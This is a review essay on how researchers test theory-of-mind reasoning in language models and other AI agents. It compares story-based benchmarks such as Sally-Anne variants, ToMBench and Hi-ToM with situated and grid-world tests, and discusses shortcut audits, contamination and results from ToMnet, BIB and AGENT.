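# Situated Evaluation of Mental-State Reasoning in AI Agents

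## Story tests and situated tests of mental-state reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to others, and to use them to predict or respond to what others do. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then studied how children acquire it, and computer scientists later borrowed their tests for AI, mainly for large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When applied to a machine, the term describes what the system can do and does not imply that it is conscious.

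Most tests of mental-state reasoning in AI systems are story tests, in which the researcher gives the model a short written scenario and then asks a question with a known right answer. In a situated test, the model has to infer mental states from events in a simulated or real environment, interaction with a partner, or both. Much of the design of both kinds comes from the Sally-Anne experiment, which used a story about a moved marble to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs.

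### The false-belief task

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for it?

The correct answer is that the character will look for her marble in the basket, because she did not see it being moved to the box. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first task of this kind in 1983. Children usually begin to pass at about four, and younger children tend to point to the box, where the marble is.

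The task works only if Sally is wrong about where the marble is. If she had watched Anne move it, the right answer would be the box, and a child could give that answer by reporting the marble's actual location. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) adopt two conditions that psychologists set for a valid test: the mental state must differ from the subject's own, and the subject must not be able to get the answer by a simpler process than reasoning about minds. A false belief meets the first condition, and most of the argument about language models has been about the second.

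Questions also differ in their order of belief, which is the number of mental-state attributions a question requires (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*). "Where is the marble?" is zero order, "Where will Sally look?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second order. In the plain story, the first-order and second-order questions have the same answer, so a subject could pass the second by answering the first. The answers differ if Sally peeps through the window, unnoticed, while Anne moves the marble. Sally will then look in the box, but Anne still expects her to look in the basket.

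In a companion test, the unexpected-contents or "Smarties" task, the subject knows that a crayon box holds sweets and has to say what a newcomer will expect to find in it.

### The usual format for AI

Researchers turned these tasks into large sets of questions that a computer can mark. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, wrote 2,860 of them from scratch, to avoid contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. One runs roughly as follows:

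- **Story:** Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him.
- **Question:** Mike feels guilty, not proud. Why?
- **Options:** (A) He never liked the piano and his brother made him learn. (B) He played a bad mistake and fears that people will find out. (C) The prize will not pay for a new piano. (D) His brother gives up all his free time to earn the money for Mike's lessons.

The answer is D. The model's score is its accuracy, the share of items it gets right. Twenty graduate students scored 85.4 percent on the benchmark's eight tasks, and the best model of the time, a version of GPT-4, scored 75.3 percent. But GPT-4 beat the students on the false-belief items, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the many similar stories already in circulation and their rigid template. Some benchmarks use a stricter measure, story accuracy, which counts a story only if the model answers every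 question about it correctly.

### The dispute of 2023

The argument over whether language models have theory of mind intensified in February 2023, when Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which tested models on forty false-belief tasks. Kosinski (2023) reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 percent of the tasks, like children of three and a half, and that a version from January 2022 solved 70 percent, like six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 solved even more. In one task, a bag holds popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99 percent probability as the word for what Sam believes is in the bag.

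*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on false-belief stories with a few words changed. In one set, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". When the bag was made of transparent plastic, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 percent probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98 percent when Sam could not read, 97 percent when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87 percent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. A second set followed the Sally–Anne pattern. John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. Asked where *Mark* thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 answered "basket" with 99 percent probability, even though Mark had moved the cat himself.

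One of Ullman's results also depended on the spacing in the prompt. When the sentence about the transparent bag was about what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 leaned towards the correct answer, popcorn. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure there too, and Ullman traced the discrepancy to a stray double space that made the model favor chocolate.

Ullman's larger point was that a high average score does not make up for complete failures. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply. Kosinski responded by tightening the test. The later version of his paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), added three controls to each task, in which the character's belief is true because she looks inside, the label is right, or someone tells her. It also added a reversed copy of every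 story, and a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. GPT-3.5 models now solved 20 percent of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75 percent, again at the level of six-year-olds. GPT-3.5's high early scores therefore did not hold up under the stricter test, but GPT-4's results still supported Kosinski's general conclusion.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a wider check the same year, using six tasks and three ways of eliciting answers. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) reports that Shapira's team found no robust theory of mind even in GPT-4, and that models relied on shortcuts, surface features that give an answer away. The title of Shapira's paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

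A model can fail an altered story for reasons other than an inability to reason about minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, modified the transparent-container item step by step and concluded that models often miss the common-sense point that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Such a model could track beliefs well enough and still be wrong about what Sam can see. Success can also have more than one explanation. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied to Kosinski that researchers should first rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning, as researchers who study animal behaviour have learned to do.

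### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The plain Sally–Anne task no longer separates strong models. De Haan and colleagues gave three first-order and three second-order versions to OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini. Grok-3-mini made the only error, on a second-order story. The researchers also wrote new items based on Ullman's originals, which may now be in the training data, and the models passed most of the new ones.

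Nearly every model still failed when containers were transparent or when an object lay *on* a container instead of in it. All the models scored zero on the second alteration. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude's reasoning summary describes this as "a classic false belief task" and predicts that Adu will go to the chest, although a flower on a suitcase is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues think the model lacks a mental picture of the room. The summary is at least as consistent with the model having recognised a familiar template and stopped reading closely. Two items per alteration are too few to decide between these explanations.

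Accuracy also falls as nesting gets deeper, but how much depends on the prompt. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with its own procedure, RecToM. The test used 400 questions from Hi-ToM, a benchmark of moved-object stories with 15 answer options per question.

| Accuracy on Hi-ToM (%) | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
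| GPT-5.4, step by step | 100 | 88.75 | 60 | 68.75 | 71.25 |
| GPT-5.4, RecToM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, step by step | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 83.75 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, RecToM | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

RecToM has the model turn each sentence of the story into simple facts about who and what is where. From these it builds the view of the first character in the question, keeping what that character observed and assuming that earlier beliefs persist when the character observes nothing new. It then builds the next character's view from the first one, and repeats this for each remaining character. The model can then answer a zero-order question, "where is the object?", from the innermost view. GPT-5.4 therefore achieved the perfect score with a procedure that supplied the nesting. The procedure also needs rules about who can observe what, which Hi-ToM provides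 (a character in a room sees what happens there). Lei and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended settings may not come with such rules.

On BigToM, a set of more naturally worded first-order stories, GPT-5.4 scored 99 percent with step-by-step prompting alone. On FANToM, where characters join and leave a conversation, it scored 88 percent without RecToM and 97.5 percent with it. A typical remaining error was to assume that a character who arrived near the end of a discussion had heard all of it.

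Broader tests give conflicting results on how models compare with people. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that people scored 0.89 on a harder version of ToMBench, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.61 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. GPT-5 did worst on intentions, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.90 for people. But Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *CoMMET*, which uses stories that unfold over several turns and questions that require written answers. On stories whose questions can be answered from text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a story accuracy of 93 percent and GPT-5.4 reached 87 percent, compared with 76 percent for the human participants. The participants sometimes overthought a story or overlooked a detail. It would be rash to treat either human score as a fixed standard.

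CoMMET also found errors that resemble the old ones. In one example, a father can see a small and a medium cookie, but not a large one on a shelf outside his view. His daughter asks for "the big cookie". The correct answer is that he will pack the medium one, the biggest he can see, but most models, including GPT-5.4, chose the large one. When told that he had packed the medium cookie, they explained that the large one might be too much for a snack.

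### Seven kinds of mental state

The cookie problem starts from what the father can see, and only then becomes a problem about what he believes. To keep such things apart, AI researchers often use a scheme called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS, which Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues drew up in 2020 from a review of tests for children up to five. It has seven categories:

- **Beliefs:** what a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly.
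- **Intentions:** what a person has settled on doing, which an onlooker can sometimes read off a failed attempt.
- **Desires:** what a person wants, with or without any commitment to act on it.
- **Emotions:** what a person feels, including feelings that are mixed or hidden.
- **Knowledge:** what a person knows or does not know, for instance because she never looked in the box.
- **Percepts:** what a person can see or hear from where she is.
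- **Non-literal communication:** what a person means beyond the literal words, as in sarcasm, white lies and jokes.

A good score in one category is weak evidence of ability in the others. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs but was poor at spotting a faux pas, a remark that offends by accident. They attributed this to its tendency not to commit to a conclusion, since follow-up tests suggested that its inferences were sound. Benchmarks have still concentrated on beliefs, and ToMBench left out percepts because they require visual cues. The category scheme comes from tests for small children, so it largely omits the subtler social reasoning of adults.

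### Settings and roles

Ma and colleagues also sorted benchmarks by setting and by the role of the tested model. A physical setting has places, objects and lines of sight, while a social setting has other parties who talk or respond to one another. A model is an observer if it only watches and answers, and a participant if it acts or speaks and so changes what happens next.

| | Observer | Participant |
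|---|---|---|
| **Physical setting** | MMToM-QA: from video and text of a person looking for things in a simulated home, the model infers that person's beliefs or goals | SymmToM: agents move around a grid and exchange information, and each has to keep track of what the others know |
| **Social setting** | FANToM: the model reads a conversation that characters join and leave, then says who knows what | G4C: the model speaks as game master in a fantasy role-playing game and steers the players with hints |

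Some benchmarks do not fit neatly into the table's cells. SymmToM is social as well as physical, because its agents communicate. FANToM is a story test because it is a fixed transcript. Ma and colleagues' labels do not change this, since they applied them to every benchmark, including written stories.

Whether the model is an observer or a participant matters more for what a test can measure. All observers get the same record, and a wrong answer has no effect on the episode. When the model is a participant, researchers can test literal theory of mind, which is whether it can correctly state what its partner believes or will do, and also functional theory of mind, which is whether its actions suit that particular partner.

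In 2023, Ma and colleagues counted only three of the 21 benchmarks in their table as making the tested model an active participant. These were SymmToM and two collaborative tasks in a simulated 3D world, MindCraft and CPA. To count as a participant, a model had to perceive its surroundings, reason about others, communicate with them and act to complete a task. The table also lists G4C and another text-generation benchmark as having social interaction, but neither is among the three. The task listed for MindCraft and CPA is inference, and only SymmToM is listed as a task in which agents learn to act. The same paper tried out a small grid-world test, with the model as observer.

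Later reviews show that the number and variety of benchmarks have grown faster than the model's participation in the situations they test. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) roughly doubled the 2023 table. Most of the additions are still questions about a text, though a few have several agents work together, for example in a search-and-rescue task on a grid. The April 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues describes story tests that have expanded to fourth-order beliefs, long conversations, video and a wider range of mental states. It still calls story tests the most common kind, classes all the datasets in its main review as "passive benchmarks", and covers the interactive ones in an appendix. CoMMET comes closer to conversation, with several turns and feedback after each answer, but its designers still describe it as story-based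 and leave interactive settings to future work.

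## The arguments for leaving the story format, and the objections

Ma and colleagues use a survey of benchmarks to argue that researchers should stop using stories as stand-ins for psychological tests and instead place language models in simulated environments and live exchanges. They give three reasons. First, psychologists put their subjects in a situation, whereas a story only describes one. Second, narration oversimplifies some mental states, especially differences in what two agents can see. Third, researchers can randomise a simulated scene, which makes contamination and shortcuts less likely.

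### Being in a situation and reading about one

A helping task for infants and apes shows that a test can depart far from the story format. David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello published it in 2009, using infants aged 16 and 18 months. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues gave it to 34 apes (chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans) at Leipzig Zoo.

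Each ape first learned to unlock two boxes. An experimenter then put an object in one box and left the room. While he was away, an assistant moved the object to the other box and locked both. The experimenter came back, tugged at the box he had used but couldn't open it, shrugged, and slid both boxes within the ape's reach. The researchers recorded which lock the ape touched first. In the comparison condition, the experimenter watched the assistant move the object, then tugged at the same box, which was now empty.

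If the experimenter missed the move, he presumably wants his object, and a good helper would unlock the box that now holds it. If he watched the move, he must have another reason for wanting to open a box he knows is empty. On average, the apes chose the box with the object in 76.5 percent of trials when the experimenter had missed the move and 53.1 percent, close to chance, when he had seen it. They got a grape whichever box they chose, so they could not learn the answer from the rewards.

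*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides mental-state reasoning into two steps: deciding whether and how to use theory of mind, and then making the inference. A story test largely settles the first step, because anyone who reads "Where will Sally look?" knows that Sally's view matters. The apes had no such cue, since nobody told them what the experimenter had seen or asked them what he believed.

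However, psychologists also use stories. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic Sally–Anne task as a skit that the experimenter acts out with two dolls before asking the child a question. The child watches the skit rather than reading it, but a written version is still closer to the original than the argument for leaving the story format suggests.

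The tests that omit the question have also replicated poorly. *Actions do not speak louder than words* calls the infant helping result at least partly replicable, but warns that the task may measure an understanding of goals rather than beliefs. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* reports highly variable results and several failed replications. In its own data, infants who did well on the task at 18 months did no better on theory-of-mind tests in childhood.

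A second non-verbal method, anticipatory looking, records where a child looks just before an actor reaches for something. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, twice failed to reproduce the best-known result, with 48 children and then with 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tried again with 160 toddlers and two of the original authors on the team. They found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated the actor's action at all, so the toddlers' looking could not be used to test whether they were sensitive to belief. Great apes, however, passed a version of this test in 2016. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, discusses that result in the context of a long debate over whether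 animals attribute mental states.

The premise is true, but it supports less than Ma and colleagues want it to. A situated test can show whether a subject takes someone's beliefs into account unprompted, which a story test can hardly do. But its results are no easier to interpret, and with a written question researchers at least know what they asked. *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (Buttelmann, 2017) responds to a critic of the infant study who argued that the infants were reacting to the social situation and not to the experimenter's state of mind.

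### What a narrator flattens

Story benchmarks describe events at a high level ("Sally entered the kitchen") and leave out positions, paths and lines of sight. Ma and colleagues argue that a text-based test of who can see what often becomes a test of understanding negation. If the narrator states that Sally did not see an object being moved, the model does not have to work out what she could see. They also argue that stories leave little room for coordination, such as two agents agreeing on a joint action.

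They also grant that stories could in principle cover every kind of mental state. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) took the format some way in that direction with ExploreToM, a program that generates stories. Its characters can become distracted by a phone or spy on a room unnoticed: "While this was happening, Diane witnessed it in secret." Text can therefore show that characters know different things, but it does so by stating who saw what, which was the complaint about the story format.

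A more awkward objection is that a simulated scene usually reaches a language model as text anyway. Ma and colleagues' own grid-world trial described the map and the agents' moves in a written prompt, along with what the agents could observe. Such a prompt differs from a story in degree, because the model has to work out from a list of moves which room Red was in when the ball moved, while a story generally reveals this.

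Images reduce the narrator's role further. In the grid-world questions of *MindZero* (2026), a model sees part of a person's path and has to infer which two coloured blocks that person means to put together. It also has to match the words of the question to blocks in the picture. But images may add less than expected. MMToM-QA, the simulated-home benchmark, supplies both video and text. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's scores on it with and without the video. Before any training, the model scored 45.0 percent with the video and 39.4 percent without. After the paper's best training method, it scored 83.3 percent with the video and 78.5 percent without. The model got most of what it needed from the text, in which somebody had already described the scene.

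The point about flattening therefore holds for percepts, but only in tests where the model must work out for itself who can see what. A grid world loses much of its advantage over a story if the prompt states this.

### Random scenes and generated stories

Ma and colleagues propose using simulation to reduce contamination. Researchers can generate layouts and action sequences that are unlikely to be in any training data, and can hold back whole environments to test whether a model copes with a new one. Ma and colleagues also expect randomisation to help against shortcuts. Many story benchmarks are built from a few templates, so sentence structure or word position can reveal the answer.

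But a program can also write new stories, as ExploreToM does. A language model first proposes a plausible cast, place and set of objects. The program then builds a plot from a list of permitted actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. Each action has preconditions (Charles cannot enter the kitchen if he is already there) and updates a record of where things are, what every character believes, and what they believe about one another's beliefs. The questions and answers come from this record. A human annotator who checked 100 of the answers agreed with 99 of them.

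To find plots that a given model gets wrong, the program uses A\*, a standard search method that keeps extending the most promising partial solution. Each partial story *s* receives a score, and lower is better:

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

Here *g*(*s*) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The second term, *h*(*s*), is 0.1 times the share of 50 random continuations that fail to meet the researcher's requirements, such as having three characters and two rooms. The search therefore tends towards stories that are hard for the model and meet the requirements. With one set of actions, GPT-4o answered 9 percent of first-order questions correctly. On a mixed sample of the stories built to be hard for it, with second-order questions included, it scored 61 percent.

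None of this requires a simulated scene, so the contamination argument supports using generated tests rather than fixed ones, whatever the format. Sclar and colleagues also found that at least 78 percent of the plots they assembled at random needed no theory of mind, because all the characters would have given the same answer to every question. Simulation designers should worry about this too, since agents wandering at random through a grid world would presumably produce much the same result. Designers have to arrange for someone to miss something important, and doing so repeatedly introduces patterns into the tests.

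Zhong and colleagues looked for such patterns in eight benchmarks. They asked a language model to propose simple rules for guessing the answers, turned each rule into a few lines of code, and ran it on questions the model had not seen. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as an option's length, predicted the right answer. Four of the eight benchmarks failed the audit, including ToMi, an older set of templated moved-object stories.

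| Benchmark | Rule that ignores what anyone believes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost character in the nested question leaves | 95% overall, 99% on third- and fourth-order questions |
| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container; for "beginning", name the first | 75% overall |
| FANToM | Answer "yes" if the person's name appears in the short version of the conversation; reject any option containing "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |
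| ExploreToM | For rooms, name the only or most prominent one; for containers, name the latest, or the first if the question is about the beginning | 91% overall |

ExploreToM, which appears in the table, searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. This search doesn't exclude stories that can be answered with a rule the model doesn't use.

A benchmark can also contain a shortcut that models don't use. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored more than ten points below the rules on these benchmarks. In Lei and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 with ordinary step-by-step prompting also scored well below the rule on Hi-ToM's deeper questions, so it was evidently not following the rule.

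The four benchmarks that passed do not all use the situated format either. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM show people in simulated homes, while OpenToM and ToMATO are written stories and conversations. Zhong and colleagues attribute the problem to the kind of question. Shortcuts are common when a model only has to keep track of objects and people, and less common when the question is about intentions. They acknowledge that their audit may have missed some shortcuts.

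Ma and colleagues concede that grid worlds have shortcuts when the layouts vary too little. They cite *Mind the Gap* (2022), in which Aru, Labash and colleagues use an experiment by members of their own team as the main example. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), a subordinate agent learned to go for food when a dominant agent could not see it and to stay away when it could. A formula combining the dominant agent's position, the direction it faces and the position of the food would produce the same choices without perspective-taking. Aru and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues' *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), in which a network trained on the movements of grid-world agents learned that those agents could hold false beliefs. They present these as possible shortcuts and do not show that any agent used one.

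### Reasoning without the furniture

A failure on a short story is easier to interpret than a failure in a situated test, because the story doesn't require the model to navigate. In a simulated house, a model may make a wrong move because it misread the map, forgot an earlier room or issued a badly formed command, none of which involves reasoning about other minds. Researchers can check for these errors by running the same task with every agent given full information, but they have to build and pay for that extra run.

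Stories isolate mental-state reasoning less completely than they appear to. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answer depends on which character is asked about from questions on which all the characters would agree. GPT-4o scored 58 percent on the first group and 37 percent on the second, and the other two models they tested showed the same pattern. Many of the failures therefore came from losing track of the plot. The search had picked these stories for being hard, so the exact proportions mean little, but a low score on a long story does not measure theory of mind any more purely than a low score in a simulated kitchen does.

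### High scores without written-out beliefs

The evidence so far shows that some benchmarks have shortcuts. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked what models do when they train on such material. They trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, leaving out fourth-order questions. They trained some models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and an answer and is rewarded if the answer is right and in the required format. They trained others with supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone.

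After reinforcement learning, the smallest model went from 24 to 86 percent on fourth-order questions it had never trained on, but its reasoning did not improve to match. The models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote much less than before, and the two smallest often just repeated the answer or mimicked the prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88 percent shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41 to 79 percent. The largest models, however, kept a usable account of who believed what. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini such an account with the conclusion removed, its accuracy rose from 31 to 77 percent. Yet fine-tuning on bare answers beat reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM at every model size.

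Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without explicitly simulating mental states, the ability the benchmarks were meant to test. They are right to hedge, because a terse reply shows that a model did not write out the characters' beliefs, but does not show what the model computed before answering. They also tested only one family of fairly small models and none of the reasoning models of the time.

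*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) supports the sceptical reading. Its model, trained on Hi-ToM up to the third order, scored 73, 78, 87 and 94 percent on first- to fourth-order questions. Deeper questions ought to be harder for anyone working through nested beliefs, but they are easier for a model that has found the rule in the table above. None of the paper's training mixtures produced a significant gain on the held-out OpenToM.

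Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that situated tests escape this problem only in part. Fine-tuning on bare answers raised the accuracy of a Qwen model that accepts video from 45 to 74 percent on MMToM-QA and from 43 to 75 percent on MuMA-ToM. Reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning reached 83 and 81 percent, so the reasoning helped. But it also helped on OpenToM's stories, where accuracy was 89 percent, compared with 83 percent for fine-tuning on bare answers. All three benchmarks passed the audit.

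In all of these tests the model is an observer, but making it a participant does not remove the difficulty. In repeated games where two players choose whether to cooperate, an agent can do well with tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. Aru and colleagues point out that this requires no model of the other player.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

In experiments around 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello found that a subordinate chimpanzee will go for food that a dominant one cannot see. The subordinate may work out what the dominant can see, or it may have learned to leave food alone when a dominant is facing it. Animal researchers have argued for decades about how to interpret such behavior.

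This difficulty is general because animals observe circumstances, such as who was in the room when an object moved, but never beliefs. If an animal could predict behaviour from those circumstances by attributing a belief, it could make the same prediction using a learned rule that links the circumstances directly to the behaviour. Any action that fits the first explanation therefore also fits the second.

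A good control can eliminate a particular rule as an explanation. Buttelmann and colleagues worried that their apes had relied on something like "whoever does not know where his object is will be looking for it", so they ran a second experiment with 29 of the apes. In one condition, the experimenter saw the object go into a box before he left. In the other, he left while the assistant was still holding it. He did not know the object's final location in either condition, but he had a false belief about it only in the first. The apes chose the box with the object in 72 percent of trials in the first condition and 50 percent in the second, a difference the rule cannot explain.

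Another rule could explain the results of every condition in both experiments, including the chance-level results, without involving beliefs. An ape might have learned that a person who tugs at the place where he last saw his object wants that object. Buttelmann and colleagues raise a similar rule as an objection to the earlier looking test, which apes could have passed by expecting the actor to go where he last saw the object.

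Researchers can test AI systems in ways that primatologists cannot test primates. They can vary the circumstances thousands of times, so that a narrow rule eventually gives a wrong answer. They can also examine a network's internal activity. Aru and colleagues recommend training a simple classifier on this activity to see whether it encodes, for example, what another agent can see. The next step is to disable the part of the network that encodes this information and check whether the agent still solves the task. Aru and colleagues also caution that finding a shortcut does not show that the system has no other way of reasoning about minds, since human adults also fall back on shortcuts when they are busy with something else.

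The behaviour-reading problem is less damaging for a term that describes an ability than for claims about what apes understand. If a rule gives the right prediction across new partners, new places and unfamiliar cues, a user has little reason to care whether it counts as belief attribution. The user needs to know how widely the rule works, and a test in one small grid world shows that no better than a test built on one story template.

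Ma and colleagues' premise about randomisation does not favour situated tests, since programs can also generate stories and careless designs leak answers in both formats. Their premise about flattened percepts still holds when the model has to perceive the scene itself. Their premise about situations also holds as a reason to test whether a model considers other minds without being prompted. Taking part does not guarantee better inference, and in one experiment with conversing AI agents it gave no advantage over reading the transcript. But a fixed story cannot test functional theory of mind, because it has no partner who responds.

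## Grid worlds in which the model watches other agents

A grid world is a flat map of square cells on which simple agents move one step at a time. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes the basic version, a rectangle with four possible moves, and notes that the false-belief tests researchers have built on it all rely on changes in location.

To build such a test, a designer draws walls, rooms and doors, places some objects, and gives each agent a goal and a field of view. The field of view might cover everything in the agent's current room plus whatever it can see through open doors. A planning program then moves the agents towards their goals and writes every step to a log. Because the log is complete and the field of view follows a fixed rule, a program can work out what each agent saw at every step, and from that what it should believe. If *L*(*t*) is the ball's location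 at step *t*, then Red's belief about the ball is:

*B*(Red, *t*) = *L*(*t*) if Red can see the ball at step *t*; otherwise *B*(Red, *t* − 1)

Red believes the ball is where Red last saw it. A fuller rule would also cover the case where Red looks there and finds nothing. Similarly, Green's belief about Red's belief changes only when Green can see the ball and can see that Red sees it too.

The belief task in the 2023 pilot study by Ma and colleagues illustrates the rule. The map has a main room and three side rooms.

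| Step | Where the ball is | Where Red thinks it is | Where Green thinks Red thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green puts the ball in Room 2 while Red watches | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Red enters Room 1 and shuts the door | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Green moves the ball to Room 3 | Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Green enters Room 2 and shuts the door | Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Red enters Room 3 and sees the ball | Room 3 | Room 3 | Room 2 |

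After the third step Red has a false belief, but the last two columns still agree, as in the plain Sally–Anne story. They differ only at the last step, when Red learns the truth but Green, behind a closed door, doesn't see this.

The rule assumes that agents notice everything in view and forget nothing, which is reasonable for a program's characters but not for people.

### Networks trained to watch

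The first observers in this line of work were neural networks that learned from the grid itself, without language. ToMnet, the network in *Machine Theory of Mind*, had three parts. A character net summarised the agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, a mental-state net summarised the current episode so far, and a prediction net used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next.

ToMnet saw the whole map, but in the main false-belief experiment the agents saw only the five-by-five block of cells around them. Each agent had to reach a marked cell and then collect its favourite of four objects. There was a one-in-ten chance that the objects would change places when the agent reached the marked cell. If the agent couldn't see the swap, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed.

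The researchers turned this into a Sally–Anne test by having an agent see its favourite object, walk on to the marked cell and then choose whether to turn back. They varied the length of the walk. The agent became much less likely to turn back when the swap happened within two cells of it, but swaps farther away did not change its behaviour. ToMnet predicted this pattern for agents it had not trained on, although it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

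A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also predicted agents' paths accurately. The researchers attributed this mainly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which were false-belief scenes. This explanation can't fully account for the original result, because a ToMnet that had never seen a swap in training made much the same predictions. But an observer that had learned only that agents seldom react to distant things might also have made those predictions.

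In a further experiment, the agents learned to report where they believed each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict those reports from the agents' movements. The correct answer was the agent's own report rather than the output of a rule, so it could reflect the agent's imperfect memory. However, the reports did not influence the agents' actions.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests models on what infants seem to understand about goals, and leaves out beliefs. Its method comes from infant research, where babies look longer at events they don't expect. The model first watches eight short animations in which a shape goes to the same one of two objects, which is in roughly the same place each time. The objects then trade places. In one ending, the shape takes a new path to its usual object, and in the other it takes its usual path to the other object.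 The second ending looks more like the earlier animations, but it should surprise anyone who has understood the shape's goal. A model succeeds if it rates the second ending as less plausible than the first, as *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) explains.

The other four parts of BIB test whether a model:

- ties a preference to one agent and does not extend it to a newcomer;
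- accepts that an agent may settle for its second choice when walls enclose the first;
- sees that an agent fetches a key only in order to remove a barrier;
- expects an agent to take a shorter path once an obstacle has gone.

The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tried did not reason as infants do.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two-stage method with 3D animations, so it is related to the grid-world tests but not strictly one of them. It also doesn't test false beliefs. In one scenario, an agent jumps while it is behind a screen. The screen then falls, and the model should rate the scene as surprising if there was nothing the agent needed to jump over. In a scenario about effort, an agent climbs a medium-sized wall for one object but gives up at a similar wall in front of another, so it presumably prefers the first.

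Shu and colleagues compared an extended ToMnet with a program that uses Bayesian inverse planning. The program imagines how an agent with each possible goal would plan, and then reasons backwards from what the agent did:

*P*(goal | moves) ∝ *P*(moves | goal) × *P*(goal)

The extended ToMnet did reasonably well on test scenes that resembled its training scenes, but poorly when the physical layout or the scenario changed. The inverse planner did better under both kinds of change, but its designers had built in how agents plan and how objects behave, so it didn't have to learn either.

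### The MiniGrid pilot

To give this kind of test to language models in 2023, Ma and colleagues had to turn the grid into text. They used MiniGrid, a popular grid-world program. Each prompt gives the size of the map, the coordinates and colour of every object, the agent's position and heading, the moves it can make and, in most tasks, how far it can see. The prompt then shows a small map drawn in keyboard characters, with W for a wall and < for an agent facing left. It ends with a numbered list of moves, each with the agent's new position, and a multiple-choice question.

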